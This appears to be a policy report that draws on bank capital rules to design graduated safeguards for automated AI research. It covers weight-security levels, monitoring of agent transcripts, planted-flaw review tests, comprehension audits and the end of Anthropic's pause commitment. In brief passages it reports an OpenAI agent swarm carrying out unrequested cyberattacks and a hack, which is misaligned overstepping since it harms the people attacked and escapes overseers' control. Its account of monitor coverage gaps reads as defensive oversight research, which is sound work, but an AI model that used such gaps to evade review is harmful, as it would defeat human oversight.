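Bank regulators have long used graded rules, most of which concern capital, roughly the money that a bank's owners stand to lose before its depositors do. The Basel Committee, an international body that sets standards for bank regulation, requires banks to hold common equity (mainly shares and retained profits) worth at least 4.5 per cent of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Its *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* adds a "capital conservation buffer" of another 2.5 per cent. A bank that dips into the buffer can keep lending as normal, but it must retain some of its earnings instead of paying them out as dividends, share buybacks or discretionary bonuses.

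| Common equity ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep | Most it may pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7.0% | 40% | 60% |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 60% | 40% |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 80% | 20% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% | 0% |

A bank that earned €1 billion could pay out all of it if its capital ratio was 7.1 per cent, up to €600 million at 6.9 per cent and nothing at 5 per cent. To pay out more, it could raise the difference from private investors.

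The Basel Committee wanted the limits to be minimal near the top of the buffer. It expects banks to use the buffer when they make losses, and feared that harsh limits would turn 7 per cent into a new minimum. Yet the first step is the largest in the table. It wouldn't affect a bank that usually pays out half its earnings, but one that pays out 90 per cent would have to cut its payouts by a third, to 60 per cent of earnings.

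Even this short table needed official clarification. On one reading, a bank just above the buffer could pay out almost nothing, because a larger payment would take it into the buffer, while a slightly weaker bank inside the buffer could pay out 60 per cent of its earnings. The Committee rejected that reading, explaining that only the ratio before the payment counts. An AI rule with several measures and less settled definitions would probably need many more such rulings.

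National regulators can also require a second buffer, of up to 2.5 per cent, when they think lending is growing dangerously fast. They announce increases up to 12 months ahead, which gives banks time to raise capital, but reductions take effect at once, which helps banks keep lending in a downturn. The same timing would work badly for AI research, because at the rate Anthropic reported between February and August 2026, the share of research that AI leads would rise by nearly 50 percentage points during a year's notice.

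### Prompt corrective action

The Basel buffer shows how to draft a graded duty, but an older American rule called prompt corrective action provides better evidence of how one performs in a crisis. Before it existed, regulators had wide discretion over how to treat weak banks and preferred to work with them informally. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards. In about half of the cases, according to its report *Bank Supervision* (1991), the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problems. Congress responded later that year with a law that required regulators to act, and to act more severely as a bank's capital fell.

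GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the five categories as they stood during the financial crisis. The total and Tier 1 ratios compare capital with risk-weighted assets, and Tier 1 counts only the most reliable kinds of capital. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with all assets.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
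| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

A bank's weakest capital ratio decides its category. A bank with 9 per cent total capital and 6 per cent Tier 1 capital is still undercapitalised if its leverage ratio is 3.5 per cent. Undercapitalised banks must carry out a plan to restore their capital, and regulators generally have to close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days.

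The law's main purpose was to keep bank failures from costing the fund that insures deposits. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed, all at a cost to the fund. Another 25 banks failed without entering those categories. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of assets for failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1 per cent for those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the process appeared to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but this difference could have been due to chance.

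Having several steps didn't ensure a gradual response. Of the 270 banks, 108 skipped the first step and entered the process as significantly or critically undercapitalised. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Regulators told GAO that the law was not meant for such a steep economic decline. That is a fair excuse for the banks' troubles, but a safeguard that works only when conditions worsen slowly offers little reassurance for AI research.

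### Why the rule acted late

GAO's main explanation was that capital is a lagging indicator. A bank's loans, earnings or management usually deteriorate first, and its capital falls only once it records the losses. By then, regulators may be unable to save it.

Trouble was visible earlier in other figures. In the third quarter of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property amounted to 2.2 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, compared with 0.8 per cent at their healthy peers. GAO also built a statistical model that combined capital with earnings, bad loans, easily sold assets and unstable funding. Using figures from early 2008, the model estimated an average 20 per cent chance of failure within a year for banks that would fail without triggering the law, compared with about 3 per cent for healthy banks.

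Regulators had seen many of the problems coming. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, 82.5 per cent had been on a watch list within the previous two years, for a median of 631 days before failure. This somewhat overstates how well the lists predicted failure, because it leaves out banks that regulators flagged but that recovered. Regulators often did little with the warnings. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no other enforcement action until the last 180 days. That share fell to about 22 per cent later in the crisis.

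American regulators could therefore choose how to respond to the early indicators, but had to act on the late one. Congress had originally intended to require action on early indicators as well. A provision that accompanied prompt corrective action was supposed to set numerical standards for loan quality and earnings, but in 1994 Congress gave regulators much more freedom over how to apply the provision, and they made little use of it. The United States never properly tried a compulsory early trigger, so the record doesn't show whether one would have worked.

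Three regulators agreed with GAO's recommendation to consider additional triggers, though not with all of its criticism. The Federal Reserve didn't accept that its enforcement had been inconsistent, and blamed the banks' difficulty in recovering more on scarce capital than on the law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the insurance fund, worried that triggers based on anything other than capital "appear to have greater risk of unintended consequences". It had some reason for caution, because regulators had tried in the 1990s to add a measure of how concentrated a bank's loans were, but couldn't make it reliable enough. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, was less critical of the regulators than GAO was. It concluded that they had implemented the law appropriately, but that the law's reliance on capital and the severity of the downturn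 had limited its effect.

In 2013 the regulators raised the capital ratios that define the categories. They also began to discuss additional triggers, but GAO reports that they had added none by June 2015. The higher ratios probably helped, because a weakening bank falls below them somewhat sooner. But capital is still a late indicator, and the change would not catch a bank whose capital looked healthy shortly before it collapsed.

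### What carries over to AI research

The closest equivalent to bank capital is the growth rate of finished models' scores, so a scale based only on that rate could act late however many steps it had. Lighter duties should depend on earlier signs, such as the share of research that AI leads, the permissions a company gives its agents or the number of planted flaws that its reviewers miss. These duties should also apply automatically, because the watch lists show how easily a warning can lead to no action. The banks' weakest-ratio rule is also worth copying, because a company gains little from manipulating one measure if the worst of several sets its level of safeguards.

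The effect of a threshold also depends on what companies have to do to avoid triggering it. Banks often hold more capital than the law requires to stay clear of theirs, which is what regulators want. French firms avoid their threshold by staying small, which has little benefit. AI developers could stay below a threshold by automating more slowly, which might be safer, or by classifying the same work differently, which would only make the measurements less accurate. The more closely a measure tracks real authority and oversight, the more likely avoiding a threshold is to do some good.

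AI research lacks much of what makes bank rules workable. Banks report their capital every quarter under common accounting rules and have their accounts audited, while AI developers largely choose what to measure and how. Bank supervisors can inspect banks on site, remove directors and close banks. Prompt corrective action makes closure easier by giving state regulators a legal basis for resisting pressure to keep a failing bank open. No comparable supervisor enforces an AI company's decision to pause, and outside evaluators such as METR work largely by agreement with the companies they assess.

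Bank regulators also have decades of failures to learn from. GAO took its warning signs from research on banks that had failed in earlier crises, then tested those signs on hundreds of new failures. Automated AI research has caused no known catastrophe, so nobody can calculate which level of automation usually precedes one. Any numbers in a graded AI rule will start as informed guesses, and lawmakers will need to revise them as evidence arrives.

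Revision can weaken a rule as well as improve it. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* reports that American regulators' final and proposed rules since 2025 would, on balance, reduce the capital that banks must hold. Some of the changes lower the required ratios, and others alter how banks calculate the risk of their assets. An AI rule could be weakened in the same two ways. Changing the definition of AL4 could relax safeguards as much as raising a step from 25 to 50 per cent.

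A bank regulator has to weigh the harm of intervening in a healthy bank against the harm of missing a failing one. Missing one is expensive but usually bearable. The insurance fund lost almost $60 billion on more than 300 failures from 2007 onwards, and insured depositors got their money back. No fund could compensate for a catastrophe from AI research, so an AI rule should be set to allow many more false alarms than a banking rule, at least for duties that impose little burden and are easy to lift.

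## Security and oversight that rise by degrees

Most oversight duties can increase gradually as measured automation rises, but most security controls have to be added in steps. A guarded data centre also takes years to build, so work on it must begin before any measurement shows that it is needed.

### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should keep out.

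| Level | Attacker it should keep out |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state agencies, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations |

SL4 is the first level meant to defend against states. Nevo and colleagues describe an attack at this level as roughly 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million and a government's resources, compared with about ten people working for several months with $1 million at SL3. The SL4 attackers can recruit the developer's employees or break into its buildings as well as attack its computers, so a developer can't reach SL4 by improving its software alone.

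Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers at the threshold for automated research have security against top-tier states. On RAND's scale, that is roughly SL4, or SL5 if a state made the theft a top priority. States are the right attackers to plan for because a stolen research model is most valuable to whoever can run it at scale. A state with its own data centres could use thousands of copies to build a better model, while a criminal gang could sell the weights or run a few copies.

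The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, thought that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This is an informed guess, because companies don't publish their levels.

A security level is hard to divide because attackers choose the easiest way in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack. A company that has blocked 37 may be hardly any safer against a capable state, which will use the remaining one. Implementing half of the SL4 controls doesn't provide half of the protection, so a rule can't sensibly require an intermediate level such as "SL3.5".

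A company can still tighten some individual controls gradually. It can reduce the number of people with access to its model weights from 500 to 50 in any number of stages. It can also limit how much data leaves the network that holds the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them out would take 20 days under a limit of 100 gigabytes a day and 200 days under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day. A lower limit gives the company more time to notice a theft over the network, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

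Securing the weights also doesn't protect much of what automated research produces. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, which are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these insights. The report identifies 44 kinds of attack and proposes five further levels, each including the one below. For a company whose agents discover new training methods every week, protecting these insights may become harder than protecting the weights, because the company can't lock all of that knowledge in one place.

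Even staying at the same security level takes increasing effort. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more dangerous. If 10 people with AI can soon do what used to take 100, controls that were good enough for SL3 will no longer be enough, and a company will have to strengthen them even if it has not automated any more of its own research.

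### Starting before the measurement

Most published estimates of how long strong security takes are in years. According to SecurityWeek's report on the RAND study, deploying the necessary measures, which include hardware that keeps weights encrypted but can decrypt them for processing, could take five years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 controls, aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce because developers have to plan these years ahead. Five years from the RAND report is also 2029, so the estimates agree. However, the standard builds on RAND's work, so the two may not be independent.

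Both estimates are for SL5. SL4 should take less time, but it probably requires some of the same slow work, such as preparing buildings and vetting staff. Clymer and colleagues' estimate of more than two years for most safety practices is a reasonable guide until someone publishes a better one.

Automation may not leave that much time. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect to fully automate AI research between 2027 and 2028. If both timetables hold, SL5 will arrive at about the same time as full automation or up to two years after it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, raises the broader concern that faster research could outpace the development and testing of safeguards in general.

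A scale for security therefore has to be based on forecasts. One possible rule is that a company must start work on a control once there is a 25 per cent chance of needing it before it can be ready. Suppose a company puts its chance of reaching the SL4 threshold at 10 per cent within three months, 40 per cent within a year and 70 per cent within two years. It could wait to start on an access rule that takes three months to introduce, but it would have to start now on a separate network that takes a year and a secure building that takes two.

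Companies can dispute forecasts more easily than measurements, and a forecast of slower automation would let them delay the expense. Forecasts will also produce false alarms, and a secure building is burdensome and hard to undo. But the building would still be useful if automation slowed down, because valuable model weights need protection from thieves anyway. Lawmakers could avoid some of the disputes by setting calendar dates for the security work that takes longest and using forecasts for the rest.

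Another option is to delay AI progress until the safeguard is ready. Kaplan describes such a proposal from Pachocki at OpenAI. Each company would adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Nobody would have to predict when a safeguard will be needed, because each company would need to have it in place before crossing the limit. This would be a much heavier commitment than a graduated duty, since a company that was late with its monitoring would have to hold back its models.

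### How much people review now

Oversight is easier to scale, but people currently review very little of what agents do. IT之家 reports two layers of monitoring at Anthropic. A live monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 over the month. Another monitor examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's session) each week. People review about 50 of these, chosen by priority.

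One or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, from which Pistillo and colleagues calculate a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People review one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, which is between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's March 2026 account that monitors escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the company's coding agents' sessions for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's rate. But the companies count different things, and a higher rate could simply mean that more went wrong or that the monitor had a lower threshold for escalation.

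The quota in the Northgate example, where staff read at least 1 per cent of agents' work, looks unworkable at this scale. At Anthropic, 1 per cent would be 500,000 to a million transcripts a week. If each took ten minutes to read, the company would need roughly 2,100 to 4,200 full-time readers. A quota of 0.01 per cent would require about 21 to 42, which is affordable.

Rules may also work better if they set the number of transcripts that people read rather than the percentage, because the chance of finding a problem depends on the number. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a fault, reading 3,000 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example, whether the agents produced a million transcripts that week or a hundred million. A rule could therefore require 300 random readings a week at low automation and 3,000 at high automation, which would let staff detect problems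 one-tenth as common.

The readings have to be random for this to work. The 50 transcripts that reach people at Anthropic are the ones its monitors rate as most serious. It makes sense to read those first, but they reveal little about what the monitors miss. Random reading, however, would almost certainly miss a single disastrous act among 50 million transcripts. Catching it would require checking every transcript, and at this volume only AI can do that.

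### Whether review works, and how fast

Since volume is a poor guide to quality, Pistillo and colleagues propose two measures of how well review works. The first is the share of planted flaws that nobody catches. American regulators already require clinical laboratories to take a similar test, in which they process samples without being told the results, which the regulator already knows.

The measure covers the whole chain because flaws that the monitors catch can still be missed at later steps. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws and its monitors flag 180 of them. Automatic filtering passes 120 of those on to people, who recognise 90 as real problems. The company has then missed 55 per cent of the flaws, even though its monitors caught 90 per cent. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review that follow its monitors, and OpenAI lists reliability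 standards for human reviewers as future work.

The other measure is the time from an agent's action to the remedy. It includes the time a monitor takes to flag the action, the time before a person looks at it, and the time that person or someone else takes to fix the problem. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Almost 90 per cent of the delay came after the review began, so a rule that counted only the time to review would have made the response seem excellent.

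A surge of flags could greatly lengthen the delay. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that clearing 5,000 flags at 50 a week would take years (about two, by simple division). Staff would work faster in an emergency, but a company still needs reserves trained beforehand, since it can't recruit people who understand its systems in the middle of an incident.

Both measures can be tightened continuously as automation rises. The permitted share of missed flaws could fall from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, and the permitted delay from a day to half an hour. Unlike a reading quota, neither measure rewards a company for employing people who approve everything.

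### Limits on what agents may do

A company can also reduce the need for review by limiting what its agents can do unsupervised. Pistillo and colleagues report that Sarma and colleagues, in an October 2026 RAND paper, treat an agent's autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs. Setting oversight this way, rather than by a company-wide percentage, puts it where the risk is. An agent that makes code run faster on AI chips can work very independently and still affect only efficiency, while one that designs new models and tests their alignment could influence both how the company trains a successor and whether anyone notices the successor's faults.

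Pistillo and colleagues add a second dimension, an agent's resources and permissions. They consider loss-of-control risk most severe where both autonomy and permissions are high. They would measure this dimension both for each agent and for any group of agents that can coordinate. Otherwise, a company could give each of 1,000 cooperating agents a small amount of resources and report that no agent had much.

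Computing power is the easiest of these resources to limit by degrees. A rule could let agents assign up to 20 per cent of a company's experimental computing power without approval when automation is low, and up to 5 per cent when it is high. The limit would matter because experiments are a bottleneck in research. It would also slow useful work, including safety research, so a company might want a separate allowance for safety research. An agent either has access to training runs and evaluation suites or does not, so those permissions have to change in steps.

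Some decisions should stay with people at every level of automation. Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates such as approving an expensive training run, releasing a model or deploying it internally, and weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not specified which. Weakening oversight should probably require human approval from the start, since every other safeguard depends on oversight.

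Requiring a person to sign off on a decision does not ensure that the person controls it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers covertly assigned people's AI agents an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Reserving more decisions for people could make this worse if it leaves them less time for each one, so it makes sense to add decisions slowly and to test whether people still reject flawed proposals.

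### Comprehension audits

Every duty described so far depends on how much work is automated or reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, proposes a duty that depends on whether people understand the research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new training method or a finished experiment, and examines the people responsible for it. Even if AI agents did nearly all of it, in hundreds of separate runs, whoever directed them and accepted the results must still explain it.

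The examination resembles the oral defence of a thesis. It comes at short notice, might last 90 minutes, and forbids the use of AI to produce answers. No single person has to know everything, but for each important aspect someone in the group must. What counts as enough depends on the subject:

- **Deep understanding** of the design, how the code behaves, and the process the group followed.
- **Familiarity** with the main findings and the analysis of the results.
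- **Limited understanding** of what happens inside the model and why it behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully explain this.

The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, development of that piece of work stops, and the company can't release any system that depends on it, even for internal testing, until the group has fixed the shortfall. If a group fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Staff can appeal, and managers may not punish individuals for a failure.

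This avoids having to decide how much automation is too much. A company would pass if its staff understood the work and fail if they didn't, whether AI led 20 per cent of the research or 80 per cent. Automation levels don't measure understanding, and a person can approve AL4 work without understanding it.

The audits can fit into a graduated rule if the standard stays fixed and the number of audits rises. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. The same chance requires 44 audits if one project in ten would fail, and 90 if one in 20 would. A company could therefore start with 17 audits every three months and move to 90, which would detect even a fairly rare loss of understanding.

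Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects, covering 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. Accounts that submit changes in bulk received the least review. People formally reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of these accounts' changes by mid-2026, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024.

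These numbers suggest that reviewers are spreading a similar amount of attention over much more code, and don't show that they have become careless. If code nearly tripled while comments per line fell by somewhat more than half, people may be writing slightly more comments in total than before. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different samples. Where the study found no AI use, the share of ordinary changes that got any human review held steady at around 80 per cent. The share appeared lower for AI-assisted changes, but that gap disappeared when the study gave each contributor equal weight.

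Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading company, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. Auditors would need to know nearly as much as the staff they examine, and few such people work outside the companies. The audits would show whether people understand what they are building. But a group could understand its work and still be unable to read everything its agents do, so a company would also need monitoring to learn whether an agent had misbehaved.

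### An illustration of rising duties

The table combines these duties for an imaginary company, based on the share of its research at AL4 or above. The numbers are illustrative, not a published proposal or a recommendation for any real company.

| Duty | Low: under 25% | Middle: 25% to 50% | High: over 50% | How it rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | SL3, with work on SL4 under way | SL3, plus a separate network for weights | SL4 | In steps, after an early start |
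| Random transcripts people read each week | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | Smoothly |
| Planted flaws missed, at most | 20% | 10% | 5% | Smoothly |
| Time from action to remedy, at most | 1 day | 4 hours | 30 minutes | Smoothly, with trained staff in reserve |
| Experimental computing power agents may assign without approval | 20% | 10% | 5% | Smoothly |
| Decisions reserved for people | Large training runs, releases, any weakening of oversight | Also first internal use of a new model | Also which model version to build on | In steps |
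| Comprehension audits per quarter | 17 | 44 | 90 | Smoothly |

The duties that rise smoothly would take values between those in the columns. A company at 45 per cent, for example, would read between 1,000 and 3,000 transcripts a week. Its security would not change until it reached 50 per cent, but it would have spent the previous years preparing for that change. The limit on missed flaws requires a test with several hundred planted flaws, because in a smaller test chance could hide the difference between missing 5 per cent of them and missing 10 per cent.

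A published scheme arranges its duties by what AI does rather than by how much. 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, proposes five categories:

1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra restrictions.
2. AI that optimises towards a fixed goal must run in isolation, and the company must keep logs.
3. AI that proposes hypotheses and changes designs needs limits on its resources and permissions, and outsiders must test it.
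4. AI that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Full recursive self-improvement may not, in principle, go ahead without supervision, and every experiment needs the strictest security and a joint international assessment.

Most of these duties either apply or don't, so the scheme is a stepped scale. This is easier to apply than a percentage when a project clearly belongs in one category, but one company may have projects in four categories at once. The article also proposes separating the stages of research so that no single AI system can suggest a change, make it and judge the result. The illustrative table has no such duty, but one would be worth adding at every level because it protects against a faulty system approving its own work and takes no human time.

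### When reviewers run short

The scale requires more human attention as automation rises, but automation also uses up the attention available. Automation may also erode the skills needed for careful review. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding faults. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A company that needs 3,000 careful readings a week could have few staff who are still able to do them.

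A large company could manage the reading in the table. At ten minutes each, 3,000 transcripts take 500 hours, which is a working week for about 13 people. The 90 audits would also take little staff time. If four people attended each 90-minute meeting, they would spend 540 hours a quarter, roughly a thousandth of the working time of 1,000 researchers. The auditors' preparation would take much longer. These totals stay the same if the agents' output doubles, because the table sets fixed numbers rather than percentages.

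But ten minutes will often be too little. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR investigated a swarm of OpenAI agents that had taken part in a hack. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). The small team had to use AI to analyse the evidence, spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis, and couldn't be sure that the AI's reports were reliable. People would likewise be unable to follow a company's daily research without AI.

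AI will therefore have to do most of the reading. Testers can partly measure how reliable it is by planting flaws and counting how many the AI reviewers miss, but this covers only the kinds of problem the testers have thought of. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that the review is adequate. A workable division would have AI check every transcript and people handle random checks, reserved decisions and audits, where their time is most useful.

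The shortage of reviewers will still matter in some companies, and more money won't always solve it, because training a capable reviewer takes longer than starting another thousand agents. A company that couldn't find enough reviewers would have to let AI do less until it found them. This gives it a reason to train reviewers early and to have some researchers work without AI to stay in practice. If a rule excused the company because reviewers were scarce, oversight would weaken at the levels of automation where the scale is supposed to strengthen it.

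## Deciding when to pause

A company under a purely continuous scale never reaches a point where it has to stop. Each rise in automation brings slightly more reading, a slightly longer wait and perhaps another audit, and managers who accepted last month's increase have little reason to refuse this month's. A continuous scale also makes it harder for people who might object to act together. Suppose four senior researchers at the imaginary developer Northgate would each protest publicly if AI took over too much of the work, one at 30 per cent and the others at 45, 60 and 80. They would protest months apart, and the company could deal with them one at a time. If they had agreed beforehand on a line at 50 per cent, they could act together on the day Northgate crossed it. Rival companies and governments are in a similar position, because none of them wants to act alone.

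This is the most serious objection to graduated safeguards, and better measurement would not answer it.

### The case for fixed lines

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped fixed thresholds would make its staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and so finish them sooner. A promise to pause puts the most pressure on staff to do this, because unfinished safeguards then hold up everyone's work.

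A public promise also affects people outside the company. GovAI's researchers argue that Anthropic's pause commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to its reputation. An actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. They doubt that a published report, even one that called the risk unacceptable, would have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway.

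The other argument, made by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing "should not count", because people hurrying towards a release will find rationalisations. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since rules that could never be loosened would have to start out lax. But he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a company is about to cross the line in question, and that companies should be willing to accept real losses to keep a rule they have come to think is foolish.

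The first of these arguments doesn't strictly require a line, because a company can also commit in advance to a formula, but the other two do. Outsiders can see that a company has stopped training, but few would notice that it had read 2,400 transcripts in a week instead of the required 2,600. And a company that falls slightly short every month never has to make a decision it would be embarrassed to defend.

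### Whether a line has held

Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is the best example of one that worked. Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. To comply, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which are AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. The company credits its policy with prompting this work. However, it could afford the safeguards and could keep selling its models once they were in place.

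Anthropic's thresholds for research automation were less durable. Until February 2026, crossing the lower threshold, for entry-level research work, would have required the company to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. GovAI reports that Anthropic then replaced the two thresholds with one, at roughly the level of the higher, and no longer promised the affirmative case. It kept a similar argument only as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic thus removed the threshold it would have reached first, which suggests that companies may not keep graduated safeguards voluntarily.

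These two cases from one company can't establish much, but they suggest that a company is more likely to keep to a threshold when the safeguards it requires aren't too burdensome. Anthropic's promise to pause was its most burdensome commitment.

### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's researchers point out that this commitment always had an exception. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened it, so that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. In the third version, published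 on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the language implying that it would pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged this as the biggest change and defended it. He argued that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research. He also argued that no company could currently meet the highest security standard, and that the old rules had given Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could bring very burdensome safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky had always expected the policy to change a great deal. He had hoped voluntary practices would grow into regulation, but governments had shown far less will to slow AI than he wanted.

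Some critics replied that Anthropic's staff had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, and that a promise the company can rewrite at any time was never a commitment. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because they relied on the policy. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what. Critics also objected to treating political will as outside Anthropic's influence, since the company could help create it by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Some added that its leaders stood to gain a great deal of money by not pausing.

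GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given the company an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. The researchers thought it was better to retreat openly, though by Anthropic's own reasoning the company should have pushed harder for regulation. They were also less troubled than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

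Karnofsky's argument about competition is convincing for a pause of a year or more, but weaker for a pause of a few weeks. Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for other companies. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a unilateral pause that limits the competitive loss. A company stops capabilities research, as it defines the term, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if other companies don't follow.

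Irving also identifies a weakness in promises to pause only if rivals do. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, which companies seldom do. Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay development have this weakness because they depend on clear or strong evidence about its competitors. A company can begin a short pause with a fixed end date without first judging what its competitors are doing or how they will respond.

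### Serious but not literal

Mowshowitz no longer expects companies to apply their thresholds as written. He expects a company to change or otherwise ignore a threshold that a seemingly harmless model technically crosses, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. He takes safety frameworks "seriously" but not "literally", and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about which models to release.

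This probably describes 2026 accurately. Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research in July, four months before declaring it met, and in November it delayed a training run although no fixed threshold required it to. But if a threshold only informs the company's judgement, outsiders still have to trust that judgement, and the main purpose of committing in advance was to make that trust unnecessary.

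A notice period would help. If a company could tighten a threshold immediately but had to wait six months for a looser definition to take effect, Anthropic's July revision would not have applied until January 2027, and the company would have made its November determination under the earlier wording. It could still correct a bad definition, but not at the last minute to avoid crossing a threshold. Six months may be too short, because the people who draft the definitions can usually see a crossing coming before anyone else does.

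### Pacing instead of pausing

Over the second half of 2026, companies talked less about pausing and more about "pacing", or managing how fast capabilities advance. In June, Anthropic asked developers to agree on a way to slow down or stop before they needed one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The day before, OpenAI had published a different view, that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for pacing.

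In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Present models are far more informative, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By pacing, he means that companies would continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

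In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause because he thinks a pause could leave developers resuming from a worse position. But he complains that nobody knows how pacing would work. This vagueness lets opponents attack supporters for things the supporters don't want, and it lets supporters promise benefits that may never come.

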